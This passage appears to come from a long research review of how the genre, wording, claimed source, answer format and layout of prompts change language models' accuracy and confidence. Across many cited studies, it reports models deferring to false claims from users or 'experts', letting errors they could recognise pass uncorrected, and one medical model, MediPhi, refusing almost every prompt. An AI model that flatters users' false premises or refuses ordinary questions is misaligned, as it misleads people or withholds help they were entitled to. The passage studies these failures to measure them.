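The posts and the notes contained different false claims. The posts contained well-known myths, such as putting garlic in the rectum, while the notes contained advice that the physicians had made up, such as drinking cold milk to soothe a bleeding, inflamed oesophagus, avoiding citrus before laboratory tests, or dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate it. Dennstädt nevertheless describes the false information in the notes as "the same or similar" to that in the posts, and Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes in the Mount Sinai press release that the wording of a claim affects these models more than its truth does.

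Even a model that ignored genre might catch more of the myths, for at least three reasons. People have debunked popular myths many times in the text that models learn from, but nobody had debunked the invented advice, because it was new. Some of the invented advice is also close to what doctors recommend. And a discharge note is long and has one false sentence among many true ones, so a model can overlook the false one without believing it.

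Like the discharge notes, the vignettes are clinical texts written by physicians, but the models accepted few of the false claims in them. This suggests that a clinical style alone is not enough to make models believe a claim. The gap between notes and posts is probably due in large part to the claims themselves or to the length of the notes. To measure the effect of genre, the researchers would have had to put the cold-milk advice in a Reddit post and the garlic advice in a discharge note.

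The study does include a comparison that keeps the claim the same, in which the researchers presented each claim again with ten kinds of bad argument. Acceptance fell from nearly a third to about an eighth when the prompt added that many people supported the claim. It rose in the notes and vignettes, but not in the forum posts, when the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician confirmed the claim. These results are better evidence that models respond to a claim's apparent source than the gap between genres is. However, the models also had to report whether the text contained a logical fallacy, which may have made them more likely to reject a claim supported by an obvious one, such as the appeal to popularity.

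The models differed widely. GPT-4o, from 2024, accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged over 45%, and those with more than 30 billion were typically below 25%. The medical models did worse than the general ones, except for MediPhi, which accepted no false claims because it refused to answer almost every prompt. The average over 20 models is therefore a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

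### True stories that sound like gossip

A model that tends to judge claims in a genre false will also misjudge true ones. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, measured this error with true stories from GossipCop, a collection of articles labelled as real or fake. Of these stories, 1,421 were entertainment gossip, such as a celebrity couple on holiday, and 379 were hard news, such as an arrest warrant for an actress. Four models classified each article as real or fake from its text alone. The table shows the share of true stories that they classified as fake.

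| Model | Entertainment | Hard news | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 |

Two of the four models were clearly more likely to call a real story fake if it was about entertainment. The other two very rarely called real stories of either kind fake, which could mean that they can tell real stories from fake ones or that they rarely call anything fake. Lai measured how many fake stories a model catches only for DeepSeek, which caught about half.

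The two groups of articles differ in content as well as style. Hard news in this collection tends to rely on public records, such as a toxicology report, while gossip is often about private life, where there may be no record to check. To separate the effects of style and content, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 true entertainment stories as hard news and gave both versions to all four models. If the gossipy style caused the false alarms, the rewritten stories should have produced fewer of them. DeepSeek called five of the 50 stories fake in each version, while GPT-5.2 called 11 of the originals and 16 of the rewrites fake.

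The increase in GPT-5.2's false alarms may be chance. The rewrites corrected two false alarms and created seven new ones, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time if each change were equally likely to go either way. The rewrites were also 40% shorter than the originals and kept only about half of the names. A vague story may seem less credible than a detailed one, so the missing details could have hidden an improvement from the soberer style. Lai reasonably concludes only that style is not a sufficient explanation.

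Lai sorted the one-sentence reasons that the models gave for 85 of the false alarms. In 34%, the model treated a claim about private life as impossible to verify, in 25% it dismissed the genre of entertainment journalism, and in 7% it did both. The remaining third fitted neither pattern. A model's stated reason isn't always what caused its answer, but these reasons suggest that the subject matter contributed at least as much to the false alarms as the genre did.

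Lai also tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt. Reminding the model that celebrity news can often be verified didn't reliably help, nor did asking it to pick out the factual claims first. The best prompt described the model as a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism. When DeepSeek judged its 249 false alarms again under the original prompt, it still called 155 of them fake. The fact-checker prompt corrected 77 of these, or about half. DeepSeek still caught about as many fake stories as before (54% against 51%), so the prompt had not simply made it less likely to call stories fake.

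The true benefit is probably less than half. The other 94 of the 249 false alarms had disappeared when Lai just repeated the original prompt, even though the settings were meant to remove randomness. Some of the 77 would presumably have disappeared on another repetition too. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the fact-checker prompt corrected 3 of 33 false alarms but turned 7 correct verdicts into new false alarms.

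### One falsehood in nineteen wordings

Researchers can avoid the problem of unmatched claims by writing one false statement in many ways. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, did this for 3,462 facts, using 19 kinds of wording. For the false claim that London is the capital of France, the kinds include:

- a plain assertion ("The capital of France is London")
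- formal language ("The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London")
- a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France")
- an appeal to authority ("According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London")
- a report of someone's belief ("My brother believes the capital of France is London")
- talk to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London")

After each statement, the researchers asked the model whether Paris is the capital of France and, separately, whether London is. A model followed the statement if it answered no and then yes, and followed its memory if it answered yes and then no. They used only facts that the model got right in both forms without the statement. Their measure is the context-following rate:

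context-following rate = times the model followed the statement ÷ (times it followed the statement + times it followed its memory)

Suppose a model follows the statement for 30 facts, follows its memory for 50, and says yes to both questions for the other 20. The measure leaves out those 20 because the answers are inconsistent, so the model's rate is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%.

The researchers ranked the 19 kinds of wording by persuasiveness for each of 16 small open models (1 to 30 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families). Wording addressed to a child, commands, formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals ranked significantly higher than they would in a random ordering. Counterfactuals, reports of belief, tentative statements and questions ranked significantly lower.

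We would expect part of this ranking from a sensible reader. The World Factbook is a better authority on capitals than somebody's brother, "might be" is weaker than "is", and formal language may suggest a reliable source. But wording addressed to a child is among the most persuasive, and it doesn't suggest expertise in geography. Some of the persuasive wordings are also more like instructions than evidence. If someone writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether London is the capital, "yes" is a reasonable answer within the supposition. A high rate can therefore mean that the model is following the user's premise, not that it has been misled.

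Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false statements less than smaller ones did. Post-trained models usually followed them less than base models, but the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agreed with the false statement 18 percentage points more often than its base model.

### Confident colleagues

Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, tested the same idea on medical exam questions. Before each question, they told the model that other physicians had rejected a particular answer, which was the correct one. They described the physicians as either novices or experts, who had either "ruled out" the answer or thought it "might not be" right. The eight models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three 8-billion-parameter models based on Llama 3.

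Lim and colleagues report that the confident wording increased errors the most and that attributing the opinion to experts also increased them. GPT-4o was the most easily misled. The accuracy of the small Llama-based models changed little and sometimes improved. Lim and colleagues suggest that commercial developers train their models more heavily to please users, which makes the models defer to users more.

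There are two reasons to be cautious about the main finding. The published list of prompts labels the "ruled out" wording as hedged and the "might not be" wording as definitive. This is probably a mistake in the list, because the description of the method labels them correctly, but if the analysis also swapped them, the main finding would be reversed. Every prompt also told the model to choose the correct answer "accordingly", which reads as an instruction to use the physicians' opinion. A model that follows instructions well would then do worse, which could explain why performance fell most in the more capable models.

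In some questions, the false hint may have pointed to the right answer. One asked which of five drugs was not likely to be causing a patient's symptoms, and the correct choice was bromocriptine. When told that experts had "ruled out" bromocriptine, Llama 3 took this to mean they had ruled it out as a cause, and chose it. The researchers present this as a right answer with faulty reasoning, but Llama 3's interpretation is a natural way to read the prompt. Questions like this could account for some of the improvements.

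### Textbooks, friends and conspiracy forums

Two further experiments keep a false or misleading statement fixed and change only its supposed source. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into false statements in five languages. It put each statement in a message from a student who asked for search terms or study resources and attributed the statement to a textbook, a teacher, a friend, the internet or nobody. In another version, a professor asked for academic papers about the statement. Neither user asked whether it was true. The seven models tested included GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Qwen 3.5 models.

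The models questioned or corrected the false statement in 65% of their replies. They did so less often when the student attributed it to a textbook than to a friend, and this pattern was similar across languages. They corrected it more often when the researchers asked directly whether it was true, although the difference was smaller for the Qwen models. So the models often failed to mention errors they could recognise.

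A model asked for search terms rather than a verdict may reasonably focus on supplying them, but a student revising from a false statement would want to know it was false. Many of the corrections were also easy to miss. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which two or three contained any correction, and 29% of replies mixed correction with praise or agreement. The researchers showed a sample of replies to 300 people. English speakers who read replies with an explicit correction marked the false statement as inaccurate in only 47% of their ratings afterwards, compared with 29% for indirect corrections.

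Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, used a wider range of sources. They chose questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, then put a misleading passage before each question. The passage was attributed to an anonymous user on a conspiracy forum, a popular technology blog, or a biography in the journal Nature backed by "verified documents". In some tests, the researchers made the passage false by taking facts about the right answer and replacing its name with a wrong one. In others, the passage gave true facts about a wrong answer, such as Leibniz when the right answer was Newton.

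With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy was lower when the passage came from the blog or from Nature than when it came from the conspiracy forum. The source's reputation thus had some effect on the model's answers, even for facts it had seemed able to recall perfectly. But the prompts also differ in other ways. The forum version includes a statement that the user gave no sources, which is itself a warning. The Nature version describes the passage as an account of "contributions to the field", which implies that the person in it is relevant to the question. These phrases may account for some of the difference in accuracy.

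Xu and colleagues also measured how well each fact fitted with the rest of what the model knew. For every question, they wrote roughly eight related ones, such as whether a city in the answer is in a certain county, and checked how often the model got those right. They then compared the 35% of facts with the highest accuracy on related questions to the 35% with the lowest. The table gives Qwen3's accuracy after a misleading passage from one of the sources. Before the passage, its accuracy was above 99% in both groups.

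| How the model answered | Well-connected facts | Poorly connected facts |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 85.4% | 75.2% |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 66.1% | 59.3% |
| After a request to reconsider its first answer | 90.2% | 84.1% |

Well-connected facts were more resistant to misleading passages, but they also tended to be better known and easier, so the connections may not be the reason. Step-by-step reasoning made this model much easier to mislead, perhaps because it gave the passage more influence on the answer. Step-by-step reasoning had less effect on some of the other models.

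### When trust in a genre is reasonable

Clinical notes are usually more reliable than forum posts, so a careful reader should give them more credit. Whether a model gives them too much depends on the strength of its own evidence against the claim. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds that a claim is false are the prior odds for its genre multiplied by the strength of the model's own evidence against it.

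Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of the recommendations in clinical notes and 30% of the medical claims on a forum are false. Suppose also that the model's knowledge is evidence against a particular claim, and multiplies the odds that the claim is false by either 20 (moderate evidence) or 10,000 (overwhelming evidence). In the moderate case, the odds that a claim in a clinical note is false rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%.

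| Strength of the model's knowledge | Probability that the claim is false, in a note | Probability that the claim is false, on a forum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 17% | 90% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99% | 99.98% |

A perfectly rational reader with moderate knowledge would accept the claim in the note and reject it on the forum, but one with overwhelming knowledge would reject it in both. A difference between genres is therefore an error only when the model knows enough to reject the claim but accepts it because of where it appeared.

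If entertainment stories are more often false than hard news, a model that can't look anything up should rate them less likely to be true, and will therefore label more of the true ones false. Lai describes this as reproducing a hierarchy in which journalists look down on entertainment reporting. That may be so, but a fair reader who knew the error rates would make the same errors. The case for calling the lower rating a mistake is strongest for stories that were widely confirmed before the model's training ended, because the model could have learned that they were true.

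For the invented advice in the discharge notes, we would need to know how each model responds when asked about the advice on its own. If a model rejects the cold milk advice when asked directly but accepts it in a note, it had the knowledge and didn't use it. If it accepts the advice either way, the problem is missing knowledge, and the genre has little to do with it. The instructions also matter, because someone asked to find errors in a note has reason to suspect it contains some and should rely less on the usual accuracy of notes.

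The other experiments come closer to showing a real error, because the researchers first checked what the models knew. Du and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found that models gave up facts they had previously answered correctly. Still, 30 right answers out of 30 don't prove overwhelming knowledge, since a model that is right only 90% of the time would manage that about once in 24 attempts. Models also gave up well-connected facts less readily, but Bayes' rule predicts this if those are the facts they know best. The clearest failures are in *Pushback in a Haystack*, where the models often corrected a statement when asked about it but let it pass when a student mentioned a textbook. *When Helpfulness Backfires* similarly reports that models carried out medical requests even when they knew enough to see that the requests were factually flawed.

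When a model has the relevant knowledge, a prompt that gets it to use that knowledge improves accuracy. In tests by Xu and colleagues, asking for a second look raised accuracy. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, the researchers made each reply begin with "Wait a minute", and some models then corrected false statements in English as often as they did when asked directly. The phrase also led the models to object to some true statements.

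## Experiments that change the answer format and layout

Models corrected false statements more often when asked for a verdict than when asked for search terms, so the kind of reply a prompt calls for matters. If a model does better on an exam item than on an open-ended forum post, the reason may be that the exam item lists the possible answers, rather than anything about exams as a genre.

### What a list of options adds

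A multiple-choice question might ask which planet has the shortest day and offer Jupiter, Venus, Mercury and Mars. Someone who doesn't know may remember that Venus and Mercury turn very slowly, rule them out, and guess between the other two. They also see Jupiter in the list, which they might not have thought of on their own. Someone who would have answered "I don't know" to the open question now has to choose.

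There is a standard correction for guessing. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest. Then:

observed accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

k = (observed accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

An observed accuracy of 70% therefore implies that the model knows (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 60% of the answers.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the model guesses at random. If the model can always rule out two options, it guesses right half the time, and 70% accuracy implies that it knows only 40% of the answers. If the wrong options are popular misconceptions, it may guess right only 10% of the time, and 70% accuracy implies that it knows 67%.

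### The same questions in four formats

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared formats directly. They had language models rewrite each of 11,842 items from six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, as a true/false statement, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and an open question. They kept only items that had a single clear answer without the options. People who checked a sample of the rewrites judged that about 92% preserved the original answer.

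Each format had three wordings, and an item counted as solved if the model answered at least two of them correctly. Three language models graded the fill-in and open answers by meaning. The table gives results for GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, before and after further training on other items.

| Further training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in | Open | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four |
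|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| Random 30% of items in all four formats | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| All items in all four formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 92.2% | 19.6% |

Before the extra training, GLM4-9B did much better on true/false statements than on open questions, but guessing can explain the whole difference. Random guessing would get half of the true/false items right. Correcting the model's true/false accuracy of 62.6% for guessing gives 2 × 0.626 − 1, or about 25%, which is close to its scores on the fill-in and open questions.

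Guessing probably doesn't explain all of the advantage on multiple choice. With four options, a model that made the same random guess in all three wordings would solve 25% of the items, and one that guessed again for each wording would solve about 16%. Those rates imply that GLM4-9B could identify between 30% and 38% of the answers without guessing, compared with the 27% it could produce for open questions. The gap is larger if we allow for the items with up to ten options, where a guess is less likely to be right. Recognising an answer or eliminating the alternatives seems to be easier for the model than producing the answer unaided.

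GLM4-9B solved 24.8% of items as fill-ins, the hardest format, so it could not have solved more than that in all four formats. It solved 12.1% in all four, or about half of the items it solved as fill-ins. GLM4-32B, a larger model from the same family, solved 26.0% of items in all four formats without extra training.

Training on more multiple-choice questions raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but did not improve performance on open questions. A higher multiple-choice score may therefore not mean better answers for people who ask in their own words. Training on 30% of the items in four formats, with the same total number of examples, improved performance in every format, so the gain came from the variety of formats rather than the amount of training.

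It is less clear what the model learned from that variety. Training on every item in four formats raised the corrected true/false score from 25% to 55%, but the score on open questions only from 27% to 34%. The test items did not appear in training, so the model can't have memorised their answers there. It may have learned how the rewriting models tend to phrase false statements, since the same models wrote both the training and the test versions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the same training improved scores by only 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the format.

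### When the right answer isn't listed

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, tested working out an answer separately from selecting it. They gave five models 300 school mathematics problems as short-answer, multiple-choice and true/false questions, and people checked every step of the models' reasoning. The last of the five multiple-choice options was "Something else". The table gives the share of correct final answers.

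| Model | Short answer | Multiple choice, answer listed | Multiple choice, "Something else" correct | True/false, "true" correct | True/false, "false" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 91.3% | 97.7% | 93.0% | 97.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6% | 83.7% | 16.7% | 75.7% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3% | 77.3% | 19.0% | 73.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 58.7% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 98.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.0% | 10.7% | 5.3% | 47.7% | 37.0% |

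When "Something else" was correct, GPT-3.5 still reasoned correctly on 80% of the problems but chose the right option on only 17%. Like other models, it often picked the listed number closest to its own result. GPT-4o reasoned correctly on 93% of these problems but chose the right option on 98%, because a wrong result that matches none of the listed numbers also leads to "Something else".

Gemma 7B nearly always answered "true". It scored 54% averaged over true and false statements, and correcting for guessing would give an estimate that it could solve about 8% of the problems. But it solved 59% when it had to give the answer itself. The correction fails here because it assumes that a model guesses at random on problems it can't solve, and Gemma favoured one response instead.

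Some of the low scores come from the grading method. A program graded each reply by looking for the correct option label. With five options, Llama 3.2 1B scored 10.7%, below the 20% expected from random guessing, even though its reasoning was correct on 46% of the problems. Many of its replies must have lacked a label the program could recognise. When people graded the reasoning instead, 12 of 15 comparisons between short-answer and multiple-choice mathematics showed no significant difference.

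Small changes in the response words also affected accuracy. On true statements, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 76% to 49% when the answer options were "Yes or No" instead of "True or False". When the prompt also included an instruction to solve the problem first, accuracy was almost the same with both wordings (80.3% and 80.0%). GPT-3.5 often answered before working on the problem, so the choice of words had more influence than it should have.

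These problems contain all the information needed to solve them, so the experiment doesn't test recall. The format affected the reasoning more often on a second set of 300 problems, which involve deducing facts from a short story. Reasoning was significantly better with short answers than with multiple choice in 7 of 15 comparisons and significantly worse in 3.

### One fact at a time or five at once

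In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 3,000 facts from 600 Wikipedia articles. They asked for each fact both separately and in a longer query that combined five questions on the same topic. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers by meaning and agreed with a person on 92% of the short answers and 95% of the long ones.

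All but the two smallest models were more accurate when they answered one question at a time. For 22% to 27% of the facts, depending on the model, the answer was right in only one format, in most cases the short one. In the long queries, average accuracy fell steadily from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth.

The order of the questions may account for some of that decline. A language model, o3-mini, wrote the five questions from each article, and it may have tended to start with the best-known fact. To test this, an experimenter could shuffle the five questions, or ask the tested model one question at a time and check whether accuracy still declines from first to fifth.

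Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also report "momentum", in which a model that has just got four facts right has a 57% chance of getting the next one right, compared with 24% after three errors in a row. They interpret this as successes and errors reinforcing themselves. But we would expect streaks even if no answer affected the next, because half the topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed, and a run of correct answers is a sign that the topic is well known.

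The long and short queries are both plainly worded questions, but they differ in how much they ask. The experiment therefore doesn't show how accurately a model would state the same facts when writing an essay or a biography.

### Instructions to be brief

A short reply leaves little room to dispute a question's premise. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but no dedicated reasoning models. Some questions came from satirical news. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A correct reply has to reject the premise, but one model described a secret agreement with Italy.

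When the system prompt asked for a brief answer, 11 of the 17 models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation of this kind, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues, who work for the AI testing company Giskard, suggest that a brief answer leaves out the explanation needed to reject a false claim. A model can name a country in one word but needs a sentence to say that the story is a joke. The finding applies to questions with a false premise and gives no reason to expect the same loss on a question like "What is the capital of France?"

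*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports the opposite effect on ordinary test questions. Telling four large open models to be brief raised their accuracy by 26 points. But Hakim tried this on only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones.

That choice makes an improvement likely even if the new prompt is no better. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, it will get about 30 wrong. If it is then asked those 30 again in new words that don't affect its accuracy, it should get about 21 right, up from none. The selection favoured the small models, yet they lost only 3 points with brief answers, so it may not explain the whole gain. Testing the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems would show how much of the gain is real.

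### Spaces, brackets and option labels

A prompt's layout can change without changing the words of the question. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied features such as capital letters, line breaks and the mark between a heading like "Answer" and the text after it. They tried ten random layouts for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

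Sclar and colleagues found a median difference of 7.5 percentage points between the best and worst layouts across the open models, which included three sizes of LLaMA-2. The largest difference was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median difference of 6.4 points. The effect persisted in larger models and with more worked examples, and a layout that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another. The researchers therefore recommend reporting a range of scores over several layouts.

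The best and worst of ten scores will differ somewhat by chance. With 1,000 questions, accuracy near 50% and answers that varied at random between layouts, the difference would be about 5 points. So a typical difference of 7.5 points is modest evidence of an effect on any one task, but a difference of 76 points can't be chance.

In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with multiple-choice questions about images. They combined four kinds of option label (such as A/B/C/D and 1/2/3/4), four ways of marking off the label and three separators between options, which made 48 layouts. They also rotated the order of the options so a preference for one position couldn't affect the results. On one set of questions, the accuracy of the open model LLaVA-OV differed by nearly 50 points between two layouts.

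The way the models split text into tokens was a large part of the cause. Some models turn "(A)" into the tokens "(A" and ")", so the letter A, which the model has to give as its answer, never gets its own token. Layouts that merged the letter with the bracket in this way cut accuracy by an average of 43% for LLaVA-1.5, 31% for LLaVA-OV and 18% for Qwen2-VL. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL lost no accuracy when the tokens were merged. Gemma-3 keeps the letter separate in every layout, and its accuracy varied the least.

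Newer models were less sensitive to layout but still affected by it. On V\*Bench, which asks about small details in images, GPT-5.2 mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% across the 48 layouts, and GPT-5.2 nano between 57.2% and 61.4%. These ranges include some chance variation. The 50-point difference is not a good guide to how current models behave.

For three of the question sets, Rosenthal and colleagues also removed the answer options and had a language model grade the open answers. The seven models' ranking on open answers had almost no relation to their multiple-choice ranking for one set, and agreed moderately with it for the other two.

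### How much of the effect comes from grading

Sclar and colleagues scored models by checking either which option had the highest probability or whether the reply began with exactly the expected answer. Hua and colleagues, who ran the test of twelve prompt templates described earlier, argue that scoring methods like these create much of the prompt sensitivity that researchers have attributed to models.

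On most of the six benchmarks, rigid scoring made both the scores and the rankings of models unstable. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the average correlation between the rankings under two different templates was 0.30 with rigid scoring and 0.92 when a language model graded the written answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

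Two further results support their argument. For mathematics problems, an existing scoring program that recognises equivalent expressions gave nearly the same stable rankings as the language model grader. So a program can work well if it accepts every correct form of an answer. They also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, from the family that had varied so much with layout in 2023. Its standard deviation across templates fell from 14 points under rigid scoring to 2 points under grading by meaning. Newer models are therefore unlikely to look more stable only because developers have fixed their sensitivity to layout.

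A lenient grader could hide real differences, so the hand-graded sample matters. Agreement in that sample was 73% overall but varied widely between benchmarks, as the table shows for 50 questions from each.

| Benchmark | Questions | Model | Same verdict under all twelve templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | Gemma-2 | 86% |
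| OpenbookQA | Elementary science | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | Stories and film scripts | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Gemma-2 | 52% |

Some sensitivity therefore remains, especially on hard questions. The high figure for SimpleQA may partly reflect questions that the model always got wrong. But one differing answer out of twelve breaks full agreement. The agreement statistic that Hua and colleagues report implies that two random templates would give different verdicts on at most about 9% of questions overall.

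The templates for NarrativeQA come closest to a change of genre. They include imitations of a game show, a legal deposition, a fairy tale and a military briefing. When a language model graded the answers, average scores hardly differed between templates. But each prompt contained the story that the question was about, so GPT-4.1-mini and the other models were reading equally well under each instruction, and the experiment didn't test whether their recall of facts would be as stable.

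The rest may not be purely an artefact either, because the two methods differ in what the model has to do as well as in how strict the grading is. On the multiple-choice tests, rigid scoring compared the probabilities of the options, without the model writing an answer. Under the other method, the model wrote a reply, sometimes with an explanation. Some of the instability under rigid scoring may be real instability in the model's first choice of label, which disappears once it can answer in its own words.

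### Replies to Hua and colleagues

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether language models that grade text change their verdicts when their instructions are reworded. It tested 25 of these judges on 880 items and gave each judge every instruction twice, to measure how often its verdict changed even when the wording stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement by more than this on all four tasks, and by enough to matter in practice on two. The effect was largest when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five.

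*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a larger effect from a much smaller test. Two judges chose between pairs of responses to ten questions, and new instructions reversed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 cases.

Neither result much weakens Hua and colleagues' argument. Their judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it, which is easier than rating coherence or choosing the better of two responses. Its instructions stayed the same for all twelve templates, so the wording of those instructions can't explain why scores were stable across them. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the results on ARC-Challenge, and the judge usually agreed with the human graders, though less often on NarrativeQA.

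Rosenthal and colleagues pose a more serious challenge, because they checked whether failures to follow the instructions explained the differences between layouts and found that they did not. But they let each model write only enough tokens for an option label. A model that can't connect "(A" with A might still have named the right answer if allowed to write it out, and a judge would have accepted that. Their experiment shows that layout can disrupt how a model selects a label, which matters for any test that relies on labels.

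The comparison by Liu and colleagues avoids both problems because the models wrote their open answers freely and three judges graded them by meaning. Accuracy still fell from 48% with options to 27% without them. Hua and colleagues didn't test the same item in both forms, so their result is compatible with this one. Rewording the instructions around a multiple-choice question has little effect on a model's average score, but removing the options lowers it substantially, even with lenient grading.

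## Measurements of confidence under different prompts

A model's confidence can change a lot under new instructions even when its answer stays the same. Token confidence is especially sensitive to the instructions because it depends on all the text before the answer.

### One answer after three different texts

Kim and Kang measured how much the preceding text matters. They asked five open assistant models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a short guess and the probability that it was right. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects, which gives 20 combinations of model and test. They then fixed each answer, its stated confidence and the verdict on whether it was correct. The only thing they varied was the text in front of the answer when they read its token confidence:

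- The bare question, followed by "Answer:", fills the user's turn.
- The bare question fills the user's turn, and "Answer:" opens the assistant's turn.
- The original prompt, which asks for a guess and a probability, fills the user's turn, and "Guess:" opens the assistant's turn. The model first wrote its answer in this position.

| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
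| Bare question | .149 | .309 | .568 |
| Bare question, "Answer:" moved | .185 | .297 | .549 |
| Original prompt | .732 | .308 | .757 |

The models' token confidence in the same answers was almost five times as high after the original prompt as after the bare question. The average ECE hardly changed, but only because the errors went in opposite directions. Token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. Which prompt gives better calibration therefore depends on how hard the test is for the model. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 combinations where the model got more than half the questions right, and in none of those where it got fewer than half right.

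Researchers often ask whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the one with the better ECE changed between the bare question and the original prompt. The one with the better AUROC also clearly changed in 8 combinations. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of .702, which was higher than the average for token confidence after the bare question but lower than the average for token confidence after the original prompt.

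### Why a change in AUROC means a change in ranking

Suppose a model has confidence 0.10 and 0.20 in two right answers, and 0.05 and 0.15 in two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Multiplying all four values by four makes the model look much more confident but leaves the AUROC at 0.75, as does any rescaling that keeps the values in the same order. To raise the AUROC to 1, the model would have to become more confident in the right answer now at 0.10 than in the wrong answer now at 0.15.

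In Kim and Kang's experiment, token AUROC was higher with the original prompt in all 20 combinations, so the prompt changed how the model's answers ranked by confidence. Even after they recalibrated the confidence scores for each prompt, using a curve that converts confidence into expected accuracy, the original prompt had the lower average squared error (.170 against .196). A curve fitted under one prompt worked badly under the other in every combination, so a developer who shows only answers above a certain confidence would have to reset that cut-off after changing the prompt.

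### Asking for a short answer

Kim and Kang also added the parts of the original prompt one at a time. With "Answer:" in front of the answer, AUROC was .549 for the question alone and .722 once they added an instruction to give only a short guess. The full prompt, which also asks for a probability, scored .709. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for a short answer.

One possible reason is that an assistant given only "What is the capital of France?" will often begin its reply with "The capital of France is". "Paris" is then unlikely to be the first word, however confident the model is in the answer. Token confidence after a bare question would therefore partly measure how likely the model was to reply in one word.

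The multiple-choice check fits this explanation. Every prompt in it required a single-letter answer, and changing the prompt moved the AUROC comparison by only .043 on average and never changed which measure ranked answers better. The ECE comparison moved by at most .057 for four of the models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it moved by .148 on MMLU and .343 on SciQ, so some of the effect remains unexplained.

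The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters. In the base versions of the original five models, the shift was smaller, and AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. But these base models often didn't follow the requested layout, and one gave usable output for only 12% of the questions.

Xia and colleagues put the same questions to 11 models under ten rewordings of the instruction, and compared confidence wherever the answers meant the same. On SciQ and PopQA, token confidence had an average standard deviation of only about .05 to .06 across the rewordings. All ten told the model to be concise, so rewording a request for a short answer apparently changes confidence little, even though leaving the request out changes it a lot.

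Neither team varied the genre. If the explanation above is right, a prompt written as a forum thread in which people reply in chatty paragraphs would lower a model's token confidence in a one-word answer without reducing its confidence in the fact itself.

### Stated confidence is steadier but less informative

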